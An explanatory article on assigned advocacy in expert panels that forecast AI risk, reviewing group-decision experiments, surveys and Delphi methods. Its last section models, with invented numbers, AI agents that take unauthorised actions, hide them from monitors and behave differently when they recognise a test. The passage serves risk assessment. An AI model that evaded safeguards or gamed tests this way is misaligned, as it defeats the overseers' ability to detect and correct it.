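# Assigned advocacy in joint assessments of AI risk

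## What joint assessments of AI risk are and why panels assign positions

A joint assessment of AI risk is a written judgement about a harm that AI might cause, for which a panel of experts is jointly responsible. Experts write these assessments because few of the harms have happened often enough, or at all, for anyone to count them. Assigned advocacy is one way of preparing a joint assessment. The organisers give panel members positions to argue for, whether or not the members agree with them, and the panel decides what to write only after the argument. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of the method on an AI risk panel. Support for it comes from experiments with other groups and tasks, and from projects in which AI forecasters argued their own views.

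A panel of six might have to state one probability that AI will cause more than $100 billion of damage in a single event before the end of 2030. Suppose two members are thinking of criminals who use AI to break into banks and hospitals, and two more of faulty AI software that runs part of a power grid. The fifth worries about a system that pursues goals its makers never intended, and the sixth expects smaller accidents to come first and prompt people to act in time. Real forecasters have similar concerns. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), respondents most often expected major harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, with military systems next.

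Each member of the panel has a risk model, which is a causal account of how AI leads to a stated harm, divided into steps that can each be given a probability. A risk model about the power grid might have two steps, in which grid operators hand real-time control to AI systems by 2030 and an error then goes uncorrected long enough to do $100 billion of damage. The probability of harm by this route is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of the second step if the first happens.

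Suppose one member puts the handover at 90% and an uncorrected error at 10%, while a colleague puts the handover at 10% and an uncorrected error at 90%. Both report the product, 9%, although they disagree about both probabilities. If a large exercise then convinced both that half of such errors would go uncorrected, the first member's forecast would rise to 45% and the colleague's would fall to 5%. A panel that had recorded only the 9% could not explain why the two forecasts had diverged.

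### How far apart the forecasts lie

Experts usually do not even agree on the final number. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to end in human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power, and it published the answers in September 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, 1,489 people replied. The mean was 18% and the median 10%, so the headline figure almost doubles if the mean is used. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for what seems to be the same survey. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. This spread is more telling than the centre of the distribution, which may have moved, since only about a tenth of the people contacted took part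 and their answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

Estimates differ even more between smaller groups chosen because they disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned participants put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Published ranges can mislead readers about how much experts disagree, because many of them measure something else. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, their mean probability of catastrophe within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) was 21.5%. The interval given with it, 16.9% to 26.4%, is the uncertainty about that mean. Individual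 answers varied much more, and Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" over how much probability to put on catastrophic outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert, supposing that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those dates show how unsure a typical forecaster is, and a panel in perfect agreement could produce them.

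Experts' risk estimates differ partly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The probabilities by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. (These figures are not comparable with the 21.5% above, since the harm is hundreds of times larger.) Two experts who agreed on everything else could therefore report very different risks because one expects faster progress. Those who explained their reasoning mostly accepted that faster progress raises the danger by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on this scale could happen.

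Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such reasons on a larger scale. They used language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. They compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, one from an optimist and one from a pessimist in each pair, and judged the conclusions incompatible in 82% of the pairs. The disputes were mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and an optimist, argued that countermeasures have always followed new technology and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and a pessimist, argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that rewrites itself and that an existential failure allows no second attempt. Both regard extinction as unacceptable.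 Their disagreement is about questions such as how fast capability arrives and whether people can recover from failures. Such a question is a crux if its answer would be expected to change someone's forecast of the main risk.

About three-quarters of the conclusions in the collection depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, which matters for anyone running a panel. The exact counts deserve some caution, because the speakers were podcast guests rather than members of a risk panel and language models had to infer the unstated premises.

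Pooling, which means combining several probabilities into one by a stated formula, discards all of this. A pooled 20% may come from four people who each said 20%, or from two who said 1% and two who said 39%. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts whose ratings they averaged may have imagined different causal routes to the same level of harm when rating the same risk. Panellists' reasons are often available, but a median leaves them out. In the first three rounds of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project behind the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, panellists wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation.

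### Why talking it over is not enough

Having the six experts meet and explain their views helps, but discussion has two well-known failings that assigned advocacy is meant to correct.

Groups tend to dwell on facts that all their members already know. Psychologists study this with hidden profile tasks, in which a group can find the best answer only if members share facts that each of them alone holds. In an invented example, three panel members must decide whether a cyberattack or a software fault is more likely to cause a $100 billion loss. Seven equally weighted facts bear on the question.

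| | Facts favouring the attack | Facts favouring the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three members | 3 | 1 |
| Known to one member only | 0 | 3 (one each) |
| What each member sees | 3 | 2 |
| What the panel holds altogether | 3 | 4 |

Every member arrives believing in the attack, though the panel's combined evidence favours the fault. Suppose each member mentions half of the facts they know, chosen at random. A fact known to all three goes unmentioned only if all three omit it, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. It therefore comes up 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a fact that only one person knows. On average, 2.6 facts come up for the attack and 2.4 for the fault, and the members leave more confident in the wrong answer. In this example, the facts mentioned favour the fault on average only when people mention more than about 63% of what they know.

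An advocate for the software fault would have a reason to ask the other panelists for anything that supports it. If those questions raised the chance of hearing each privately held fact from 50% to 60%, the fault would come out just ahead. But the same incentive may lead an advocate to withhold a fact that helps the rival model. Unlike AI risk panels, experiments with hidden profiles also have the advantage that the experimenter knows the right answer.

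The other failure is that members with doubts may stay silent once a majority has formed. They may reason that so many colleagues probably know something, or they may not want to hold up the meeting. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people asked to compare the lengths of lines often repeated an obviously wrong answer after everyone before them had given it. They did so much less when one other person disagreed with the majority. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reports that in business planning, groups seeking consensus without a set procedure often do worse than groups that follow one. In groups without one, some members talk too much, and the group considers few alternatives and criticises them too little.

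Assigning positions makes it easier for panel members to object, because colleagues can hardly resent someone for making the case the organisers told them to make. But colleagues can also discount an argument because it was assigned, and a role does little to help a member who stays quiet because the majority seems well informed.

In ordinary discussion, what members say gives some indication of what they think, but it no longer does once the organisers have assigned positions. A panel therefore needs each member's private forecast, a probability given apart from the role and not shown to the group at the time. Even this forecast may shift towards the assigned position, because people told to argue a position sometimes come to believe it, which psychologists call self-persuasion.

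### Neighbouring methods and where they came from

Several practices seem similar because each involves someone disagreeing on purpose. They differ in who argues, what position they argue for, and whether they believe it.

| Practice | Who argues | For what | Do they believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | An appointed critic | Against a proposal, with no duty to offer another | Not necessarily |
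| Dialectical inquiry | Appointed sides | A proposal and a full rival built on opposed assumptions | Not necessarily |
| Authentic dissent | Anyone who disagrees | Their own view | Yes |
| Adversarial collaboration | People in a real dispute, working together | Their own views, and agreement on what evidence would move each side | Yes |
| Red teaming | A separate team playing the opponent | Ways to defeat a plan or break a system | Irrelevant, since the attack works or fails |

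Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry are both forms of assigned advocacy. Devil's advocacy takes its name from the Catholic Church, where an official had the job of arguing against candidates for sainthood. Fjermestad traces dialectical inquiry to Richard Mason's 1969 study of how companies plan. To expose the assumptions behind a management's preferred plan, Mason compared it with a counterplan based on opposite assumptions.

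Dialectical inquiry requires someone to specify an alternative course of action. The management scholar Richard Cosier doubted that this counterplan was worth the trouble, and suggested that a devil's advocate might bring the same benefits without one. The dispute produced a small literature (Fjermestad counts 52 studies in fifty years). Field studies support dialectical inquiry, while laboratory experiments favour the devil's advocate.

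Cosier's argument suits a company deciding whether to adopt a plan better than it suits a forecasting panel. A good critique can be enough to stop a company from adopting a bad plan. But if a critic persuades all six members of a panel that the cyberattack account is weak, they must still give readers a probability, and for that they need some view of the power grid, the unintended goals and the accidents that might serve as warnings. This is a reason to give every serious risk model its own advocate, as in dialectical inquiry but with more than two sides.

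A panel organised this way divides its work among roles whose names come from studies of earthquake hazard. A proponent makes the case for one model in a written brief. Evaluators weigh all the models, and an integrator builds the joint result.

### Reaching a judgement without advocates

Panels have less combative ways of using disagreement, and assigned advocacy is worth the extra effort only if it improves on them. The best known is Delphi, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then revise over several rounds. Anonymity protects doubters from pressure from the majority and from the most senior person present. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, showing their experts charts of the panel's answers and the comments behind them, and 214 of the 272 stayed to the end. *Artificial General Intelligence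 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 earlier Delphi studies on the future of AI, from the decade to 2024. Delphi can clear up disagreements that come from misread definitions, but Saeri and colleagues say that it exposed differences over the probability of catastrophe without resolving them. They propose adversarial collaboration as a possible next step.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) grew out of work on expert judgement in conservation and biosecurity. Each expert first investigates the question and gives a private estimate. A facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names, and the experts discuss why the estimates differ, what the question means and what evidence they have missed. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these with a formula, so nobody has to change their estimate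 just to reach agreement.

Both methods rely on views that panel members already hold. If no member believes in the power grid model, or if the only one who does writes just two lines about it, the others will never see the model in its strongest form. Assigned advocacy is supposed to guarantee that they do.

### Three tests

Whether the guarantee is worth having depends on how the arguing affects accuracy, honesty and traceability. Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens. Organisers can measure it with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 20% therefore scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if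 it does not, and lower scores are better. No one can score a forecast for 2100 today, so panels must use questions that resolve sooner.

Members are honest if they report the probabilities they actually hold. To test whether assigned roles affect these reports, organisers can assign sides by lot and collect private forecasts before and after the argument. If the two sides' forecasts move apart by more than chance would explain, the roles have changed them. Organisers can't tell from the gap alone whether members have persuaded themselves or are still playing their part.

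Traceability is whether a reader can follow a conclusion back to the evidence and judgements behind it, using a record called a traceable account. A simple but laborious way to measure it is to give the record to an outsider and calculate the share of its probabilities that they can trace to their source.

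## Whether assigned argument makes groups more accurate

The convener, who sets up and runs the panel, must first decide whether to assign positions. Writing and arguing briefs takes days of experts' time, while averaging six private forecasts takes a minute. The extra work is easiest to justify if it makes the panel's probabilities more accurate. Researchers have tested assigned argument since the 1970s, mostly in laboratories and mostly on business problems, but they have seldom measured the accuracy of probability estimates.

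Some studies counted the facts that group members mentioned. Others asked judges to rate a written recommendation, or set a problem with a known best answer and recorded whether the group chose it. A group that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another, because it can hear more facts and ignore them, or argue well for the wrong option.

Even a group that often picks the right option can give bad probabilities. Suppose a panel answers many questions about which of two kinds of AI accident will cause more damage next year, and it picks correctly 60% of the time. If it gives each pick a probability of 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If arguing has made the panel overconfident and it gives each pick 90%, its expected score is 0.33. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. An experiment that recorded only the picks would show both versions of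 the panel beating a coin toss.

### Business cases and weak comparisons

In a typical experiment, a group reads about a company with a problem, recommends what the company should do, and lists the assumptions behind its advice. Judges then rate the recommendation and the assumptions. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan ran an influential version that compared two forms of assigned argument, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, with groups told to reach a consensus. Both forms led to higher ratings, but the consensus groups were happier with the experience and more willing to keep working together.

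A follow-up, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), compared each group's work with what its members had produced alone. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy did better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. This is a modest standard, since most groups contain someone who is better than average. *Experiential effects of dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) made the same comparison with middle managers who did strategic planning in their jobs, rather than with students.

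How impressive such results are depends on what the comparison groups did. In many experiments, they used an "expert approach", which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) describes as basing decisions on preliminary analyses and proposals by staff experts. Participants in these groups therefore read one proposal and no criticism of it. Participants in the other conditions also read a critique or a rival plan, which gave them more to think about even if the adversarial format contributed nothing.

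In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) compared devil's advocacy groups with expert-based and dialectical inquiry groups. The devil's advocacy groups considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better one than the expert-based groups did. They also outperformed the dialectical inquiry groups, which is a reason for caution if a convener plans to set several full risk models against one another.

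In *Group strategic decision making*, Fjermestad, Czech and colleagues compared dialectical inquiry with a structured way of reaching consensus, in groups whose members worked online at different times. They found no difference in how effective the decisions were. This is a tougher comparison and closer to the choice a convener faces, because the alternative to assigned advocacy is usually another structured procedure, such as Delphi or IDEA.

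The experiments also give conflicting results on which kind of assigned argument works better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse with 25 groups working on a complicated planning task, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer to produce a plan.

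Schwenk's (1989) *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* statistically combined the results of many experiments. It reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies, so the answer seems to depend partly on how a reviewer combines the results. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Schwenk's second meta-analysis, published in 1990, as showing that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not.

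In some of the early experiments, one person read a written critique alone. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that even where people worked in groups, everyone usually received the same information. The benefit could therefore have come from each person thinking harder about facts they already had. If so, a convener could get much of it by sending every expert a good written critique of each risk model and asking for a private forecast, without making anybody argue in a meeting.

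### When each member holds different facts

A panel cannot do anything its members could not do alone unless they know different things. Greitemeyer and colleagues used hidden profiles to test whether assigned advocacy helps groups combine what their members know. Their procedure gave every option its own advocate, so it resembles the one proposed for AI risk panels more closely than devil's advocacy does.

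In one experiment, 84 students in Munich worked in 28 groups of three. Each group chose an apartment to rent, a location for a sports shop, a manager to hire and a psychology professor to appoint. Each of these four decisions had three options, with 15 facts about each option. In the first three decisions, the best option had nine good points and three bad ones, but each good point was known to only one member, while all three members knew the bad points. Each member therefore saw three good points and three bad ones for the best option, compared with six good points and two bad ones for the worst.

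Half of the groups used the advocacy procedure. Each member argued for one option for three minutes, whatever they thought of it. The members then swapped options, and swapped again three minutes later, so everyone argued for every option. The group then discussed the options freely for four minutes and had to agree on a ranking. The rotation was intended to keep members from growing attached to an option. It also let them share a fact in one role that they had withheld in an earlier one. The other groups had the same 13 minutes to talk as they pleased, and the experimenters asked them to use at least nine.

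| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privately held facts mentioned, advocacy | 37% | 45% | 46% | 49% |
| Privately held facts mentioned, free discussion | 40% | 40% | 36% | 35% |
| Groups choosing the best option, advocacy | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Groups choosing the best option, free discussion | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

Advocacy groups mentioned more facts than free-discussion groups did. Over the four tasks, they mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, against 38% in free discussion, and 76% of the facts that everybody knew, against 69%, so common knowledge still dominated the discussion. The advantage in facts known to only one member was absent on the first task and appeared only with practice, which suggests that an expert panel should rehearse on an unimportant question before it turns to the real one.

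Assigned advocacy did not improve the decisions. In the three hidden profile tasks, the advocacy groups found the best option once in 42 attempts and the free discussion groups five times. Picking at random would have succeeded about 14 times in 42. The fourth task checked whether advocacy did harm. Everyone's own facts already favored the best option, and arguing for the others did not lead the groups away from it.

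The free discussion groups scored slightly higher on all four tasks. The experiment was small, and Greitemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that it had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which might explain why it found no benefit from advocacy. But a large benefit on tasks like these is unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval for the average effect, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 0.8 points worse to 0.1 points better on their six-point scale of decision quality.

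The groups failed because their members had made up their minds before they started talking. In 74 of the 81 cases where at least two members initially agreed, the group chose the option that most members had initially preferred. No group found the best option unless a member already favoured it. The videotapes show that members of the advocacy groups followed their instructions and argued independently of their own preferences, so pressure to conform can't be the whole explanation.

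In an experiment published in 2003, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information from a hidden profile, then a written record of an imaginary discussion in which every fact came up. Most stuck with their first choice because they judged the facts supporting it to be more credible and more important. Most people who read the same record without first seeing partial information chose correctly.

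Experts on AI risk resemble the people who had already chosen, because they come with views they have often published. Much of the relevant evidence is also available to all of them. Advocacy might bring out an overlooked fact about power grids without changing the mind of anyone who decided years ago. A convener who wants the argument to affect the result should therefore include some evaluators who know the subject but have not taken a position on the question.

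Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) report a more encouraging result in *Uncovering hidden profiles*. They also gave members different facts, but used a devil's advocate instead of an advocate for each option, and these groups made better decisions than groups in free discussion. Waddell and colleagues suggest that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. The hidden profile in the Munich study was very strong, because every member knew all the bad points about the best option while the good points were scattered among them. No one knows how strong the hidden profile on an AI risk panel is, or whether there is one.

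The devil's advocacy groups also experienced more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to criticising one another's ideas constructively, and warn that bad feeling may make it harder for a group to carry out its decisions. De Dreu and Weingart report that the benefits of disagreement quickly disappear as conflict intensifies. Bad feeling could also matter on a forecasting panel, even though it has no plan to carry out, because its members have to sign the same document and some may have to work together again the following year.

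### Dissenters who believe what they say

Assigned advocacy is a substitute for real disagreement. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared the two using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from seeking out information that supported the option they already preferred.

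Confidence explained part of the difference. Managers have reason to feel less sure, and so to read the opposing evidence, when they learn that a colleague

 has studied the same problem and reached a different conclusion, but not when someone objects because they were told to. However, this experiment measured what people chose to read, and reading widely doesn't guarantee that a group will reach the right answer.

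*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared authentic dissent with three versions of devil's advocacy. In these, the group either did not know what the advocate really thought, knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, or knew that the advocate did not believe it. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three.

The advocate who was known to believe the assigned position did worse than an ordinary dissenter, although both were sincere. This suggests that being given the role can itself weaken a sincere argument. Conveners often assign each expert the risk model they already favour, hoping to combine the benefits of sincere dissent and assigned advocacy. It may be better to let these experts say what they think and to keep formal roles for models that nobody on the panel holds.

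The reason sincerity matters is less certain. In an earlier experiment by Nemeth's group, a devil's advocate seemed to make people find more support for their original view, whereas a real dissenter made them consider new possibilities. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one cannot argue with a person who is pretending. A role-player never has to give way, and listeners can treat the exchange as a formality. Listeners also have a rational reason to discount the advocate. If an engineer on the panel sincerely believes that AI will bring down a power grid, her belief is some evidence that she knows something the others do not, but if the convener assigned her that position at random, the others can learn only from her arguments.

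In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), a researcher on authentic dissent reports that it leads people to search for more information and consider more alternatives, even when the dissenter is wrong. This should help a panel list the ways in which AI could cause $100 billion of damage. It is less clear that it would improve the panel's probability estimates, because members who have just spent an hour on a far-fetched route may overrate its likelihood.

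An assigned advocate can do worse than a real dissenter and still be better than no dissent. In Waddell and colleagues' study, groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that discussed freely. The case for assigning someone is strongest when no real dissenter is present, as may happen when a panel comes from one company or ministry, or when the only dissenter is too junior to argue the point forcefully.

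In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, the philosopher Agnes Callard defends the practice on other grounds, arguing that the role makes a group's inquiry more rigorous. She points to Pope John Paul II, who reduced the adversarial part of the Church's procedure for making saints in 1983. He canonised more people than had been canonised in the previous four hundred years of the process. But a pope who wanted more saints would have had reason both to approve more candidates and to weaken the office that opposed them, and no one can check which candidates deserved canonisation.

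Experts on AI risk disagree so widely that a convener can usually find someone who believes in each of the main risk models. Recruiting those people is the first thing to try. In *Improving deliberation*, a guide to group decisions, Collins also suggests that groups may do better to encourage real dissent. He reports that research on devil's advocates has had mixed results, which depend heavily on context.

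### Rival teams and working analysts

Most participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. According to Fjermestad's review of the research, the experimental groups consisted mostly of students, while the case studies involved practising managers. Leadership also played a part in the case studies but not in the experiments. These differences may help explain why dialectical inquiry looks better in field studies, though such studies rarely compare a company that used it with a similar one that didn't.

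The most famous field case is the CIA's Team B exercise of 1976. George H. W. Bush, then head of the agency, allowed outside experts to see secret material and write an alternative to its annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The CIA's analysts became known as Team A and the outsiders as Team B. Team B had three panels, on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, low-altitude air defence and Soviet strategic objectives. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the last, which became the most controversial.

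Pipes's panel argued that the CIA had counted weapons and neglected intentions, and that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Some of its specific claims were wrong. For example, it expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. The panel also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might already be in use. An advocate who treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment in this way can keep arguing a position whether or not any evidence supports it.

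The case cannot show that competing teams make estimates worse, because nobody knows what the 1976 estimate would have looked like without Team B, and the CIA's own estimates in those years also overstated the pace of Soviet modernisation. The organisers chose the members of Pipes's panel for their darker view of Soviet aims, so this was authentic dissent rather than assigned advocacy. No matching panel argued that the CIA was too alarmed.

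The exercise does illustrate a danger in the choice of rivals. If the only challenge to a middle estimate comes from one side, any compromise will move towards that side, whatever the truth is. A panel on AI risk would have the same fault if it gave an advocate to each of five routes to disaster and none to the account in which early accidents lead to effective rules. The exercise also had no integrator, and its conclusions soon leaked to the press, where people arguing over arms control used them to support their case.

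American intelligence agencies have since adopted devil's advocacy as one of several structured techniques, and a 2004 law requires analysts to use such techniques. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, surveyed 80 analysts at one agency and found that about a third never used any of them. He also reviewed a random sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies, judged the evidence for devil's advocacy to be moderate to strong, and found that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis. His experiment with 21 graduate students confirmed two of the review's other findings, but he does not report that it confirmed the one about conflict.

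RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes a preliminary review of a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques discussed a broader range of possible outcomes, though that does not necessarily make their forecasts more accurate. Careful analysts may be more likely both to use the techniques and to consider many outcomes, so RAND proposes controlled experiments to find out what the techniques themselves contribute.

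### Forecasts that someone checked

A few early experiments tested predictions. *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980) measured prediction performance, and Greitemeyer and colleagues list it among the experiments that found benefits for people working individually. It is therefore better evidence for giving forecasters a written critique than for holding a debate.

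The closest thing to a comparison between whole procedures is an experiment by Janet Sniezek, which Collins describes. Groups of five undergraduates saw 14 months of sales figures for a general store on their campus and had to predict the next month's sales. Each member first made an individual estimate. The group then tried to improve on the average of the five by one of these methods:

| Method | What the group did | Reduction in error against the average |
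|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Chose its best member and used that person's estimate | 7.5% |
| Delphi | Gave anonymous estimates in several rounds | 2.3% |
| Dialectic | Listed reasons why sales might be higher or lower than the average, then revised it | 1.3% |
| Consensus | Talked until it agreed | 0.8% |

With so few students and only one kind of forecast, the difference between 2.3% and 1.3% means little. The dialectic method was also not quite assigned advocacy, since every member thought about both directions and nobody had a side to defend. The more useful finding is that the members chosen as dictators, who were the best forecasters, moved their estimates towards the group average after the discussion, which raised their error by 8.5%. This is a good reason to write down private forecasts before anyone speaks.

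Delphi has a better record than this one experiment suggests. Collins cites a review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of individual judgements in 12 of 14 studies. That is a demanding comparison and the right one for a convener, because the panel could have averaged its members' judgements without using Delphi. But participants in Delphi studies often estimate quantities, such as next month's sales, and a method that improves those estimates may not improve estimates of the probability of a rare event.

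Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the IDEA protocol in a similar way. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and had them estimate 14 future outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled judgements were almost always more accurate than individual ones. Discussion between the first and second private estimates improved the judgements further, partly because it cleared up differences over what the questions meant. No group had assigned positions, so the experiment supports IDEA over working alone but does not compare it with assigned advocacy.

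The Good Judgment Project ran a large test of whether people forecast probabilities better in teams, as part of a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that the organisers randomly assigned volunteers to forecast political and economic events either alone or in online teams, and scored them by the Brier rule. Those in teams scored better. Their forecasts were better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time, and they were better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not.

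Team members in that project argued for what they believed, received scores as questions resolved, and could learn from their mistakes over many months. A panel on AI catastrophe gets none of this feedback. Discussion can also fail to change anything when the disagreement is deep, as it largely did when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people concerned about AI and people sceptical of the risk. Even so, a convener who cares only about the final estimate has better evidence for Delphi and IDEA than for assigned debate. In that case, assigned advocacy is best added to one of those methods when nobody would otherwise defend a serious risk model.

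Nobody knows whether adding advocates to IDEA would help or hurt AI risk panels, because no controlled trial has tested it. Such a trial could randomly assign panels to IDEA alone or IDEA with advocates, give both the same amount of time, and ask about AI events due within a year. The main obstacle is finding enough experts. Members of a panel influence one another, so each panel counts as a single observation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation in panels' scores, the organisers would need about 64 panels under each procedure, or 768 people if each panel had six members.

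The 272 experts who rated AI risks for Saeri and colleagues would make only 45 such panels. With that many, the smallest effect a study could reliably detect would be a little over 0.8 standard deviations, which is larger than most procedures achieve. Organisers could use fewer people if every panel answered some questions with advocates and others without. They would have to vary the order, because experts who have spent a day arguing against their own views may keep doing so after the roles end.

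## Turning rival accounts of AI risk into models a panel can argue

Before the convener assigns anyone a position to defend, someone has to turn each opinion about AI risk into a risk model. "Safeguards will keep up" is a reasonable opinion, but a panel can't argue about it for long because it doesn't specify which safeguards, against what, or until when. A risk model needs a precisely stated harm, a date, the steps and their probabilities, and a description of what people should expect to see along the way if the model is right.

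### From an opinion to a model

Suppose a panel must estimate the probability that unauthorised action by an AI agent will cause at least $1 billion of damage by the end of 2030. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as running programs or moving money. Its action is unauthorised if the people operating it neither asked for it nor permitted it, so a bank robbery that a thief orders an agent to commit doesn't count. The damage has to come from a single incident, and the panel must agree beforehand who will add it up and whether lost business counts. The threshold is similar to one in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

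Three panel members disagree about safeguards, such as limits on permissions, monitoring software and staff who can shut an agent down. One thinks safeguards will keep pace with what agents can do, another thinks they will lag behind, and the third expects agents to evade them by hiding what they are doing. To make their views comparable, all three use the same steps, and each gives the probability of a step assuming the steps above it have happened. Every number in the table is invented.

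| Step, by the end of 2030 | Safeguards keep pace | Safeguards lag | Agents evade safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent starts a serious unauthorised action where $1 billion is at stake | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Safeguards fail to stop at least one such action | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| The damage reaches $1 billion | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of the harm (the product) | 1% | 10% | 40% |

The third model uses 100% because it assumes that some agents will try. The first two members hardly differ over how costly an unstopped action would be, so they would waste time debating the cost of computer outages. Most of the gap between their forecasts comes from the second step.

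The members must also say what their models predict before 2030. For example, independent testers could tempt new agents into unauthorised actions every year and record the share that safeguards stop, while auditors check the logs of agents at work. If safeguards keep pace, they might still stop 95% of the actions in the tests, and the auditors should find little. If safeguards lag, the figure might fall to 70% by 2028. But agents that evade safeguards may recognise a test and either behave well or misbehave clumsily enough to be caught, so the figure could stay at 95% while the auditors keep finding actions that nobody noticed at the time. (These percentages are also invented.) A panel that watched only the tests could therefore rule out the 10% model but not tell whether the answer was 1% or 40%.

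### Rivals and additions

These three models are rivals, meaning at most one can be right about a given pathway to harm. Going by the names alone, a member could believe both that agents will evade safeguards and that safeguards will lag as a result, so the panel needs a rule to separate the models. If working agents regularly hide unauthorised actions from the people and software monitoring them, the evasion model applies. If they don't, or if they try but get caught, the panel compares the share of unauthorised actions that safeguards stop in 2030 with the share in 2026. If the share has fallen, the lag model applies. Otherwise, safeguards have kept pace.

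Other models are additive, meaning they describe separate pathways that can all occur. For example, one agent might disrupt a payment network and another might wipe a cloud company's data. If each event has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

Applying that formula to the three rival models gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 46.5%, which can't be right because the highest of their estimates is 40%. The total for rival models is an average weighted by how probable the panel thinks each model is, so it must lie between 1% and 40%. The opposite mistake is to average independent pathways, which understates the risk. A panel that averaged five such pathways of 10% each would report 10%, when the chance of at least one occurring is 41%.

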